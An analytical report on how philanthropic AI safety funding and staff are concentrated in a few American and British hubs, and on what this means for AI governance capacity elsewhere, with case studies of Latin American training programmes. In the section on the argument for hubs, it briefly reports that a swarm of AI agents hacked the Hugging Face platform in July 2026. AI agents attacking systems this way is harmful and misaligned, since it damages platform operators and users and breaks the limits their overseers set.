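# Geographic concentration of AI safety funding and its effects on governance capacity in other countries

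## How AI safety funding came to centre on a few cities

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes technical research on how AI models behave, tests of what they can do, and proposals for how governments should regulate them. AI companies and governments pay for some of this work. Philanthropists pay for much of the rest, and most of their money comes from a few American and European sources. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The people and organisations that receive the money are concentrated in a few hubs: the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, London and Oxford.

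Most countries have no AI safety hub, but all of them face decisions about how to govern AI. Critics say the concentration of funding draws experts away from other countries, lets foreign donors choose local priorities, and leaves institutions dependent on money that may not last. Defenders reply that these countries would have very little AI safety work without the foreign money. The two views are hard to judge without first defining AI safety, because the definition affects who appears to have any funding.

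### Two meanings of AI safety

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad meaning of "AI safety" in *What Is AI Safety?*. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers algorithmic bias, surveillance and misinformation as well as AI-assisted terrorism and autonomous systems that escape human control. They acknowledge that many researchers and organisations use a narrower meaning, limited to catastrophic risks from future systems. They think the choice of definition matters because the borders of a discipline affect who collaborates with whom, what funding bodies support, and which researchers politicians treat as experts.

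Some evidence suggests that published research already fits the broad meaning of AI safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of academic literature in November 2023, added papers by following citations, and kept 383 out of nearly 2,800. The largest group dealt with models that fail when their data are noisy or contain outliers. This is partly a result of the method, because the search terms included any word beginning with "robust", and the review left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears first.

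In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, explained that the funder cared most about misuse and accidents on a globally catastrophic scale. It was less likely to work on job losses and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually, do less extreme damage, and attract somewhat more attention from others.

Estimates of AI safety funding depend heavily on how the field is defined. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025, covers risks from advanced AI but excludes fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labour market. Its lowest estimate for academic research is $220,000 a year, which counts only academics connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Its highest is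 $64 million, which also includes relevant work by other academics. A university group in Nairobi that studied biased credit scoring could have a healthy budget and still be left out of the narrow count.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) interprets the same boundary much more harshly, tracing the field's neglect of discrimination to intellectual roots in eugenics. That account of the field's origins is disputed, and the pattern of funding does not depend on it. The paper is more useful here for its point, taken from earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues, that overlapping funding networks, along with shared methods and a shared concern with catastrophe, hold the AI safety community together.

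### From Berkeley and Oxford to a government taskforce

The narrow field grew out of two small institutes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who each founded one. Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but he came to think that advanced AI might be dangerous. In 2005 the institute began working on those dangers in Silicon Valley, and it now operates from Berkeley as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from the donor James Martin, who was already funding a school of interdisciplinary research there. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a long-serving FHI researcher, reports that Martin's school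 gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and that in its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director. This early geography seems to reflect little more than where the two founders and one donor had ties.

Funding grew in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit based in Boston, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The gift followed a conference in Puerto Rico that January. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants worldwide and planned to award them about $7 million. The announcement highlights eight projects, and every institution it names for them is American or British. Those eight may not be typical of the 37, but Sandberg records that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in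 Oxford received $1.8 million, roughly a quarter of the total.

Open Philanthropy had joined that round with $1,186,000 and soon became the field's main donor. In 2016 it gave $5.5 million towards a new centre at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described the grant as Open Philanthropy's biggest in the field up to then. It went on to give FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and Yudkowsky's institute nearly $10 million in 2019 and 2020. These sums are small compared with present totals. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million for spending by effective altruist donors in 2019. The two estimates come from different people using different methods,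 so they give only a rough idea of growth. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was spending about $46 million a year on AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, about $30 million.

The way these donors worked may partly explain why the new money went to established centres. Karnofsky wrote that senior staff time was scarcer for Open Philanthropy than money, and that building a field meant backing groups largely for their leadership and mission. A funder that works this way needs to know the leaders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues found a close-knit community that relied heavily on trust and reputation. None of these sources measured the effect of distance, but an unknown group in Lagos or Jakarta probably found it harder to earn that trust than one near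 the funder.

In February 2022 the field gained a third major donor, the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and as much as $1 billion, across causes affecting humanity's long-term prospects, according to The Block, in *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, though some of those grants may never have reached their recipients. On 10 November the fund's whole team resigned, warning in an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022) that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Many groups that had received money after 11 August had to return it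 in the bankruptcy process, so some recipients lost both the money they had received and the money they were expecting. The collapse also affected Brazil and its neighbours.

On 24 April 2023, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the first £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.) The announcement emphasised national capability, economic growth and the adoption of AI in public services, with safety as a condition of all three, though lists of AI safety funding often include the £100 million. In June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the months before the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain was to host.

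Britain had by then been drawing on its hub's researchers for some years. Sandberg, an insider who says his history is not unbiased, lists eight FHI staff whom Parliament had invited to present and mentions junior researchers seconded to government to advise on technology policy. A country without such an institute would find contacts like these difficult to arrange.

### What governance capacity consists of

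Governance capacity is a country's ability to understand AI, make rules for it, test it and supervise it. An outsider could observe something about each of these four parts. The taskforce as it stood in June 2023 is an example.

| Part | What one could observe | The UK taskforce, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Trained staff in ministries, regulators and universities; how long they stay; how many posts stand empty | A technology investor as chair, with experts from government, industry and academia |
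| Institutions | A body with a clear task and reporting line that survives a change of minister | A new body reporting directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary |
| Money | Size of the budget, how many years it covers, and how much comes from domestic public funds | An initial £100 million of public money |
| Legal powers | Laws that let officials demand information, test a model, fine a company or stop a release | Early or priority access to models, resting on the companies' own commitments |

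A country can be strong in one part of governance capacity and weak in another, and money does not readily make up for the weak parts. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford illustrates this, although it was a university institute and not a regulator. At its peak it had around 40 staff and a £13.3 million grant, the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring, and from 2020 it froze both hiring and fundraising. Much of the grant stayed unspent, researchers left, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. This is Sandberg's account, and the faculty might well give a different one.

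Foreign philanthropy can pay directly for people and for organisations outside government. Only a legislature can grant legal powers, so a donor can at most pay for the advice and drafting that come before a law. The number of graduates from a foreign-funded course is therefore some evidence about the first row of the table, but little about the last.

### Three claims of harm, and a rival

One testable claim is that people outside the hubs who receive foreign-funded training in AI safety emigrate, or quit local institutions, more often than similar people who did not receive it, and that the places they leave are worse off as a result. Counting the graduates who now live in London would establish neither part, because able engineers emigrate from many countries anyway. A better test would compare trainees with applicants who narrowly missed a place on the same course. Even a real rise in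 departures might do the home country little harm if the people who left would otherwise have gone into banking rather than a ministry.

Critics also hold that organisations change what they work on because of what foreign donors will pay for. There is evidence from the hubs that funding terms can have this effect. Open Philanthropy, reviewing the 2015 grant round, noted that FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. It thought this might have led some strong applicants to withdraw, and might partly explain why few of the winning projects dealt with deep learning, already a leading topic in AI research. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also points to cost, noting that a computational paper can be produced for under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands, and that past grant programmes mainly funded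 technical work.

It is hard to tell whether a donor influences the groups it funds or simply selects groups that already share its views, which changes which groups thrive without changing anyone's mind. To tell which happened, a researcher would need to know what an organisation worked on before the grant, what similar unfunded organisations did meanwhile, and ideally what happened when the donor's priorities changed. It also matters who would have funded the organisation otherwise. In FHI's early years, conventional academic funding pushed researchers into less relevant topics "just to pay the bills", as Sandberg puts it, and Open Philanthropy's unrestricted grants later let them choose their own topics.

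The remaining criticism is that the more an institution depends on one outside funder for its income, the more staff and work it loses when that funder withdraws, and the less it recovers. The FTX collapse is close to a natural experiment, because the fund failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its grantees. Those grantees could be compared with similar organisations that had other donors. The comparison would need to establish why any organisation closed, since FHI closed while it still had money from its main donor.

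The opposing claim is that outside money creates capacity that would not otherwise exist. Sandberg calls it most surprising that FHI ever started, since academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI initially had none of these. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder of similar size in the field apart from Musk, and that interested government funders appeared to be heavily constrained. Both men had an interest in saying so, Sandberg as a recipient and Karnofsky as a donor, but their point is serious. If nobody else would have paid, a fellowship whose graduates mostly emigrate may still leave behind a few specialists where there would have been none. This claim is compatible with the criticisms of outside funding, because a donor might create an institute, steer its research and then cause its collapse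 by withdrawing.

Each of these claims depends on what would have happened without the money. In a review of its 2015 grant, Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that FLI's round would have funded the extra projects without its contribution. It also thought it fairly likely that some of the round's projects would have found money elsewhere, though far from clear that most would. So the same grant could be decisive for the round but matter much less to a particular laboratory. The effect on a country is harder still to estimate, because interest in AI rose almost everywhere after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A ministry that hired its first AI specialists in 2024, after a foreign-funded course in the capital, might have hired them anyway, and comparing that one ministry before and after the course would not show whether it would have.

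## Where AI safety money and staff are now

Philanthropists gave about $540 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give around $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals are sums of the rough estimates below, which cover the main funders as of mid-2026. Some estimates are based on the funders' own numbers, and others are little more than guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
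| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund, an open grantmaking platform | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | $250 million |
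| Lightcone Commons, a grant programme new in 2026 | 0 | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | 0 | $4 million |

The table excludes two smaller funds, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (about $10 million a year) and the Long-Term Future Fund (about $3 million a year), because only rough rates are available for them.

Some of this money is counted twice. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both paying for Lightcone Commons, and Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which now makes its own grants. These overlaps are small relative to the totals, and the guesswork in the forecasts affects the totals more. The Longview forecast doubles the growth that its website showed over the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation forecast extrapolates from about $130 million in announced grants and a budget for several causes, which The Next Web puts at $1 billion or more for the year. The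 tally also omits what governments spend on AI safety institutes and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which is hard to separate from their other research spending.

Coefficient Giving's own figures are close to those in the table. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The table's $400 million for 2025 is the sum of published grants from two of its funds, so it probably covers a different set of grants from the $351 million.

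A commitment can also exceed a year's spending, since many large grants run for two or three years. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. About half of that is for global health charities, which leaves little for biosecurity and farm animals after $1 billion for AI, unless some of the AI money is for later years. Forecasts in this field also go out of date quickly. In March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI grants might not rise dramatically that year.

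By this tally, Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of the philanthropic money in 2025. If the forecasts hold, its share will fall to a little over half in 2026, even though its own giving will more than double. Applicants that Coefficient rejects would then have more funders to apply to. But this would not necessarily make funding less geographically concentrated, because the OpenAI Foundation and Lightcone Commons are in the Bay Area and Longview is in London.

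Future donors may be even more geographically concentrated. As of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both expected to go public later that year. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the two sales would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Donating a tenth of that each year would provide almost $40 billion, though only part of it would go to AI safety. Many of the new donors would be current or former employees of these two San Francisco companies.

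### Where the large grants go

The next table shows where the recipients of ten large AI grants are based. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy for most of the year, made these grants in 2025. The table is a sample, not a ranking, because Coefficient does not publish every grant and some larger ones may be missing.

| Recipient | Main work | Country | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Technical safety research | United States | $36.0 million |
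| MATS | Research training with mentors | United States | $23.6 million |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research | United States | $11.5 million |
| FAR.AI | Events and outreach, under this grant | United States | $6.7 million |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), two grants | Policy research and fellowships | United Kingdom | $5.8 million |
| University of Oxford | AI governance research | United Kingdom | $5.4 million |
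| Epoch AI | Data on AI progress | United States | $4.1 million |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Research on AI trends | United States | $3.6 million |
| ERA | Fellowships | United Kingdom | $2.3 million |

Six of the ten grants, worth $85.5 million, went to American organisations, and the other four, worth $13.6 million, went to British ones. Three Berkeley organisations (Redwood, MATS and FAR.AI) received two-thirds of the money. Not all of it was for 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, records in *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* that the $11.5 million covers two years. Open Philanthropy's published lists for that year also include grants outside the hubs, but those whose location can be identified are much smaller. They include about $580,000 to Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group, about $250,000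 for shared offices and events in Toronto, and $77,000 to a group in Argentina for research scholarships.

Headquarters are only a rough guide to where money ends up. Epoch AI has long employed people who work remotely from several countries. FAR.AI's grant pays for events and outreach, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*, and these need not happen in Berkeley. FAR.AI also has $12 million from Coefficient to pass on to academics and independent researchers, who may be in other cities. BlueDot is based in London but teaches online, and it has trained more than 4,500 professionals, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). A count by headquarters assigns all of this to the United States or Britain.

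Funding records can also understate the concentration. A scholarship listed as a grant to a distant country could pay for three months in California. Even when money does reach people elsewhere, people at headquarters may still make the decisions. An engineer in Nairobi who works remotely for a Berkeley laboratory gains skills and a salary, but the laboratory chooses her research topic, and no Kenyan institution gains a post. The headquarters count is therefore better evidence of who controls the budgets than of who receives the wages.

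### Staff and published research

The most detailed count of the workforce, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, puts the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 do technical research, and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. Its author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people worked on AI safety at each. The count covers more than the philanthropically funded field because it includes company teams and government bodies, with 40 people at Anthropic, 50 at the European AI Office and 75 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

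People who work in the field disputed some of the entries. A researcher at the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy helped to start in 2016 counted about 18 technical staff there, compared with 10 on the list, and said many Chinese groups were missing. A member of a Cambridge institute with 25 people on the list thought that perhaps a quarter of the institute's work was relevant to risks from advanced AI. The list undercounts some groups and overcounts others, so its total is probably best read as the number of people at organisations that someone searching for "AI safety" would find.

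The list does not record locations, but it includes several organisations in Beijing and a few in continental Europe and Canada. None of those listed is recognisably African, Latin American or South Asian. Small groups do exist in those regions, as the Argentine scholarships show, and this kind of search can easily miss them. Adding a few missing groups of five or ten people each would not change the overall distribution much.

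Published research is less concentrated. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 by the countries of their authors' institutions. American institutions contributed to 21% of the articles, Chinese ones to 12%, German ones to 5%, and British and Indian ones to about 4% each. British organisations received four of the ten large grants and German organisations received none, although Germany produced slightly more articles. India's output grew almost sixteenfold over the period.

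Papers are spread more widely than grants partly because different people pay for them. Universities and national science agencies employ most academics, so a professor in Munich or Delhi can write about unreliable models without approaching an American philanthropist. This is consistent with an automated classification of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, which identified about 2,300 safety papers from 2019 to 2026. Around 600 of them had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, and only 120 acknowledged Open Philanthropy. The method would miss some links, such as acknowledgements deep in an appendix, so the real share of papers with links is probably somewhat higher.

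Definitions also explain some of the difference. An index of academic articles covers much of the broad field, while the grants mostly fit the narrow definition. The counting rule also helps smaller countries, because a paper with one Indian author and five American ones counts once for each country. Among the most highly cited articles, the American share rises to 30% and the Chinese share to 16%, while India's falls to 2%. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, which disadvantages countries whose research output is growing fast, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

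The paper counts are the more encouraging of the two for governance capacity. More than 2,300 articles with Indian authors suggest that India has many people who could learn to test AI systems for a regulator, whether or not they consider themselves AI safety researchers. But no African or Latin American country is among the ten with the most articles.

### How funders find people to fund

*ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by the head of one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes several ways the organisation finds grantees. Some groups send in proposals, often in response to a public call. Others are past grantees whose funding Coefficient renews, with special attention to expanding the best performers. Increasingly, staff decide that a new organisation should exist, look for a founder, and help that person get started. This takes far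 more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and the team had closed one of its public calls to make room for it.

Renewals favour the places where funding began. MATS started as a side project of students connected with a Stanford group, and Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 people at a time. Its 2025 grant was almost a hundred times the size of the first. Berger tells this story to show that the benefits of early grants compound, which seems right, but it also means that cities without early grants have no such programmes to expand.

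The search for founders depends even more on whom the funder knows. Coefficient thinks that many suitable people work at the leading AI companies, whose main offices are in San Francisco and London. It also decides faster than it used to, and approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. A Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, makes a stranger easy to assess, but Coefficient would have to spend longer investigating someone in Accra without such a credential.

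Public calls are the most open route, but applicants who know the field's way of thinking still have an advantage. In a call for AI governance proposals, reproduced by the grants directory Granted AI, Coefficient tells applicants that knowing the perspective behind its grants will likely improve their chances, and provides a reading list. It adds that many strong applicants will probably disagree with most of its staff. Anyone can use the reading list, but applicants outside a hub will find it harder to talk to people who have already won such grants.

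Staff time may be as important as any of this. According to the recruitment post, a new grantmaker is expected to move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $130,000 per working day. At that rate, a $77,000 grant would justify little more than half a day's work. Grantmakers do not ration their time so mechanically, but this crude calculation suggests why a funder with plenty of money might neglect small, unfamiliar groups. The hours spent on each one could go to a renewal a hundred times larger. The grantmakers' backgrounds may add to the effect. A commenter on the post pointed out that the young recruits it named as examples had all studied at Harvard or Oxford.

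Smaller funders are easier for outsiders to approach. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund accepts applications at any time and usually gives between $10,000 and $150,000. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, totaling about $6 million. Coefficient's public list shows slightly fewer grants for that year, totaling about $400 million. Grants from the smaller funders pay for a person or a pilot project, but a group that wants to employ ten people for three years will eventually need a large funder.

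Personal recommendations are also a formal part of some of these systems. FAR.AI says it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record for its regranting because it has limited capacity to evaluate applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guaranteed a place in its 2025 round to applicants already approved for a "speculation grant", a faster award that individual grantors can approve, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. People who didn't know a grantor could apply for a speculation grant, but knowing one presumably helped.

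The large funders also tend to support the same groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a Berkeley organisation. Having several donors protects FAR.AI if one of them withdraws, but this overlap does little to help groups that none of these funders has noticed.

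None of this proves that funders turn down good groups because of where they are. Fewer groups in Lima or Dhaka may apply, or fewer people there may want to work on catastrophic risk. Comparing success rates by country would help separate these explanations, especially among applicants with similar experience.

### The argument for hubs

One argument for keeping the field in a few cities is that it keeps safety researchers near the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If the main danger comes from a handful of very advanced models, the people best placed to reduce it are those who can talk to the developers and to the governments with legal authority over them. For example, when a swarm of AI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside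 groups to analyse what had happened. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy, and that regulators could later hire the people who have it.

Hubs also let beginners meet mentors and funders in person. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 essay by a Coefficient grantmaker, gives several examples. Ryan Kidd was a physics student at the University of Queensland when he travelled to a workshop in Berkeley, where he met leading researchers, funders and several future colleagues. He now directs MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that Apollo would not exist without MATS and that people he spoke to in the Bay Area encouraged him to start it. The author acknowledges having selected these cases, so they illustrate how a hub can help someone but don't show how often this happens.

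The essay's broader evidence comes from a 2023 survey in which Coefficient asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. About 60% listed among their top four influences a programme or organisation that Coefficient's field-building team was funding. That figure is probably inflated because the sample was not random, some respondents came from organisations that run such programmes, and the funder itself was asking the questions.

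The most common answer, from 25% of respondents, was a university group. That slightly weakens the case for hubs, since any city with a university can have such a group. Kidd ranks the student group in Queensland as the most important influence on his career, ahead of the workshop in Berkeley. His path suggests that local groups find people and hubs later connect them to the field. If so, funding only the hubs would reduce the number of recruits who reach them.

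The simplest argument for spending near existing hubs is cost. One organiser estimated that bringing someone from South Africa or India to a conference in Britain or the United States often costs about four times as much as bringing a local participant, before visa costs. He doubted that people from far away were more skilled than those near the hubs. He had himself moved from South Africa to Boston, and felt guilty about what the movement had spent on him. Others replied that he was underrating himself and that money for local groups goes further in poorer countries.

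The reply about money seems right but incomplete. Even if air fares are too high to fly people to London, funders could still pay them to work in Johannesburg, where salaries and rents are lower. Hiring in the hubs is also expensive because nearby AI companies compete for the same staff. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year on the companies' safety teams. But lower costs don't easily give a distant group regular contact with experienced researchers, and remote mentoring probably replaces only part of that contact.

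The hub argument is weakest for policy work. Coefficient itself says that advocates benefit from funders who fit their local and political setting. For example, it says a group working on European policy is better off with recognisably European donors. The same seems to apply in Brazil or Kenya, where a think tank that depends on Californian money may struggle to persuade ministers that its advice serves their country. Local staff also know which ministry has the relevant powers and which officials are likely to use them. In international bodies where each state has a vote, one well-informed adviser to a small government can matter more than another researcher in Washington.

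Much of the disagreement is about what the money is for. A donor who wants to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe the most per dollar has good reasons to fund technical research in Berkeley and policy work in Washington, and can argue that people in Nairobi benefit from a safer world too. That work is much less help to a Kenyan regulator who has to decide next year whether a hospital may use an AI system to read scans, because it does not directly supply the staff, budget or legal powers the regulator needs.

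## Latin America: training programmes paid for from abroad

In Latin America, foreign AI safety donors have paid mainly for training. Since 2022 they have funded camps, fellowships and courses for students and young graduates, mostly in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina. The two best-known programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. A newer group, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, is still growing, although volunteers do most of its work.

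### Condor Camp

Condor Camp was a short residential programme for Brazilian university students. It offered lectures on technical research and governance, career advice, and time with visiting speakers. It grew out of a project that Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer, had started at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism. His successor as director, Carmen Medina, writes in Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* that Rethink's incubation programme created the camp. Rethink was also its fiscal sponsor, so an organisation abroad handled its money.

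In mid-2023 Araujo wrote an account of how projects like his had fared in low- and middle-income countries. He drew on Condor Camp and on conversations with dozens of other organisers, but did not count projects or their budgets. He wrote that donors had money for experiments until November 2022, and that many projects in these countries were experimental. The collapse of FTX then removed one large donor and made the others slower and more cautious. Araujo thought that experimental projects probably suffered most, which fits large funders' habit of renewing familiar grants. From March 2023, public interest in AI made the subject respectable again and Open Philanthropy gradually resumed its grants, but projects had to meet a higher standard than before.

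The crisis lasted only a few months, but Araujo argued that this was long enough to lose people for good. He wrote that young people in poorer countries more often help pay their family's bills and more often feel they will get few chances to succeed. Some had moved on by the time money returned, and others did not want to go through such instability again. If he is right, a six-month gap in funding does more damage in Recife than in Berkeley. Comparing staff turnover at projects in rich and poor countries over that winter would be a good test, but nobody seems to have done it.

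The donors' reputation was also a problem. Araujo had heard reports from Brazil, India and Mexico of professors warning newcomers, including Condor participants, that AI safety was cult-like and not rigorous. Brazil had no well-known institute that students could point to in reply, as they could in Oxford or Berkeley, so the scandals around a few foreign donors probably did more to shape the field's reputation there.

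Condor Camp was among the projects that recovered. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a grant of $301,197 in June 2023, and Good Ventures' *Condor Camp* (2024) records another of $652,465. Both pages describe the camp as a place for students to discuss existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. *Condor Camp*, a news item from the Brazilian university Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), instead calls it an event on humanitarian problems. The difference in wording may have been deliberate, since Araujo acknowledged that he had more than once presented AI safety alongside causes that seemed more obviously relevant to Brazilians.

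The third camp took place in Mexico City in February 2024, with 17 places for Brazilians, seven of which went to students from FGV's school of applied mathematics. Later that year Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, an appeal for donations, reported that 4% of participants in the three camps had gone on to AI safety positions, 23% to some kind of AI safety research and 25% to community-building, and that 32% had shifted towards careers in the field. If the first two camps were about the size of the third, 4% would be about two people.

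These figures probably overstate the camp's effect. It sent follow-up surveys to its last two cohorts, and 70% of people replied, but those whose plans had changed were presumably more likely to do so. In the latest cohort, 82% thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar outcomes without the camp, but participants can only guess at that. Araujo himself listed as a risk of such projects that the most talented people might have found opportunities abroad anyway.

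The percentages don't show what may be the most useful result for Brazil's own capacity. Two participants wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and started a class on it within FGV's undergraduate degree in AI. The university can keep teaching the class after the camp has ended.

In November 2024 Condor ran a camp in South Africa for 24 people, at a cost of about $61,000. Five participants named funding as a barrier to entering the field before the camp, and ten did by the end, apparently because they had learned how few paid positions there were. Condor Camp had closed by mid-2026, for reasons that are unclear. The FTX collapse cannot have directly caused the closure, because both large grants came after it. The closure would count as a funding shock if the funder declined to renew its support, but not if the organisers chose to stop.

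### Two programmes in Mexico City

The EA Mexico Residency Fellowship opened on 1 November 2022, ten days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. It provided housing, an office and meals for effective altruists of all kinds, not only those working on AI safety. Answering questions about the programme online, Sandra Malagon wrote that the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme had sponsored it. According to *Reflecting on the EA Mexico Residency Fellowship*, it cost about $332,600 for roughly 100 participants and ran until the end of January. The residency continued after FTX collapsed, but the organisers cancelled the events they had planned for the community in Mexico City because effective altruist groups in much of the world had stopped their outreach after the scandal.

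One participant complained that most of the visitors were not Mexican and that many had little contact with Mexican members. This person calculated that the same money could have employed eight Latin American organisers for a year at $40,000 each. Malagon thought the comparison was unfair because there had been money for both at the time of the grant. She was probably right about that, but the money available for such work fell greatly within two weeks of the opening.

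The AI Futures Fellowship ran for eight weeks in January and February 2024 at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a university in Mexico City. Fellows worked on a project with a mentor and usually aimed to write a research report. They could come from any country, and the mentors, who received $1,000 each, could work remotely. The fellowship's source of funding is less clear than Condor Camp's, though American donors connected to effective altruism have funded nearly all of the region's safety programmes.

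That February the fellowship's organisers posted *Coworking space in Mexico City*, asking whether others would like to share their office in Condesa, an expensive district. Several Mexicans objected. One wrote that local members had proposed the same thing a year earlier, and that one of the fellowship's organisers had considered it unviable at the time. The local project never went ahead. The same commenter reported a wider complaint that foreign groups' projects took priority over similar local ones.

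The organisers replied that they were running a university programme on AI and had no plans to build an effective altruist community in Mexico. Both main staff members were Colombian, and most of their close colleagues at ITAM were Mexican. The organisers considered the office cheaper than it looked because it came with services that would otherwise have required another employee. They also said it had allowed them to subsidise places for people from poorer countries.

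The exchange does not show why the earlier proposal failed, and a funder might reasonably prefer a team that already runs a programme. If the complaint is accurate, though, donors selected among groups rather than changing what those groups wanted. Mexican organisers wanted a shared office before and after the foreign money came, and the money affected who would run it and where it would be.

The fellowship has since closed, again for unclear reasons, but Mexico still has people working on AI safety. In 2026 a local group, AI Safety México, ran sites in Mérida and Guadalajara for Apart Research's hackathon across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The group chose two cities, despite the extra work, to reach people a single site would have excluded.

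### Buenos Aires

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) started in 2024 and recruits mainly around the University of Buenos Aires. Its 2026 donation appeal, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, described BAISH as the largest hub in Latin America, with more than 250 people in its online group. More than 80 people have taken its courses, and its monthly events attract 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers.

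The community's main route into research is a scholarship programme called AI Safety Argentina. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records that Open Philanthropy gave it $77,000 in March 2025 to connect students with established researchers at the university. Six scholars took part in the second half of that year, and the next round has 15 places. Scholars work 20 hours a week for six months and receive $600 a month, according to BAISH. Because the mentors already work at the university, some of the experience should stay there even if every scholar leaves.

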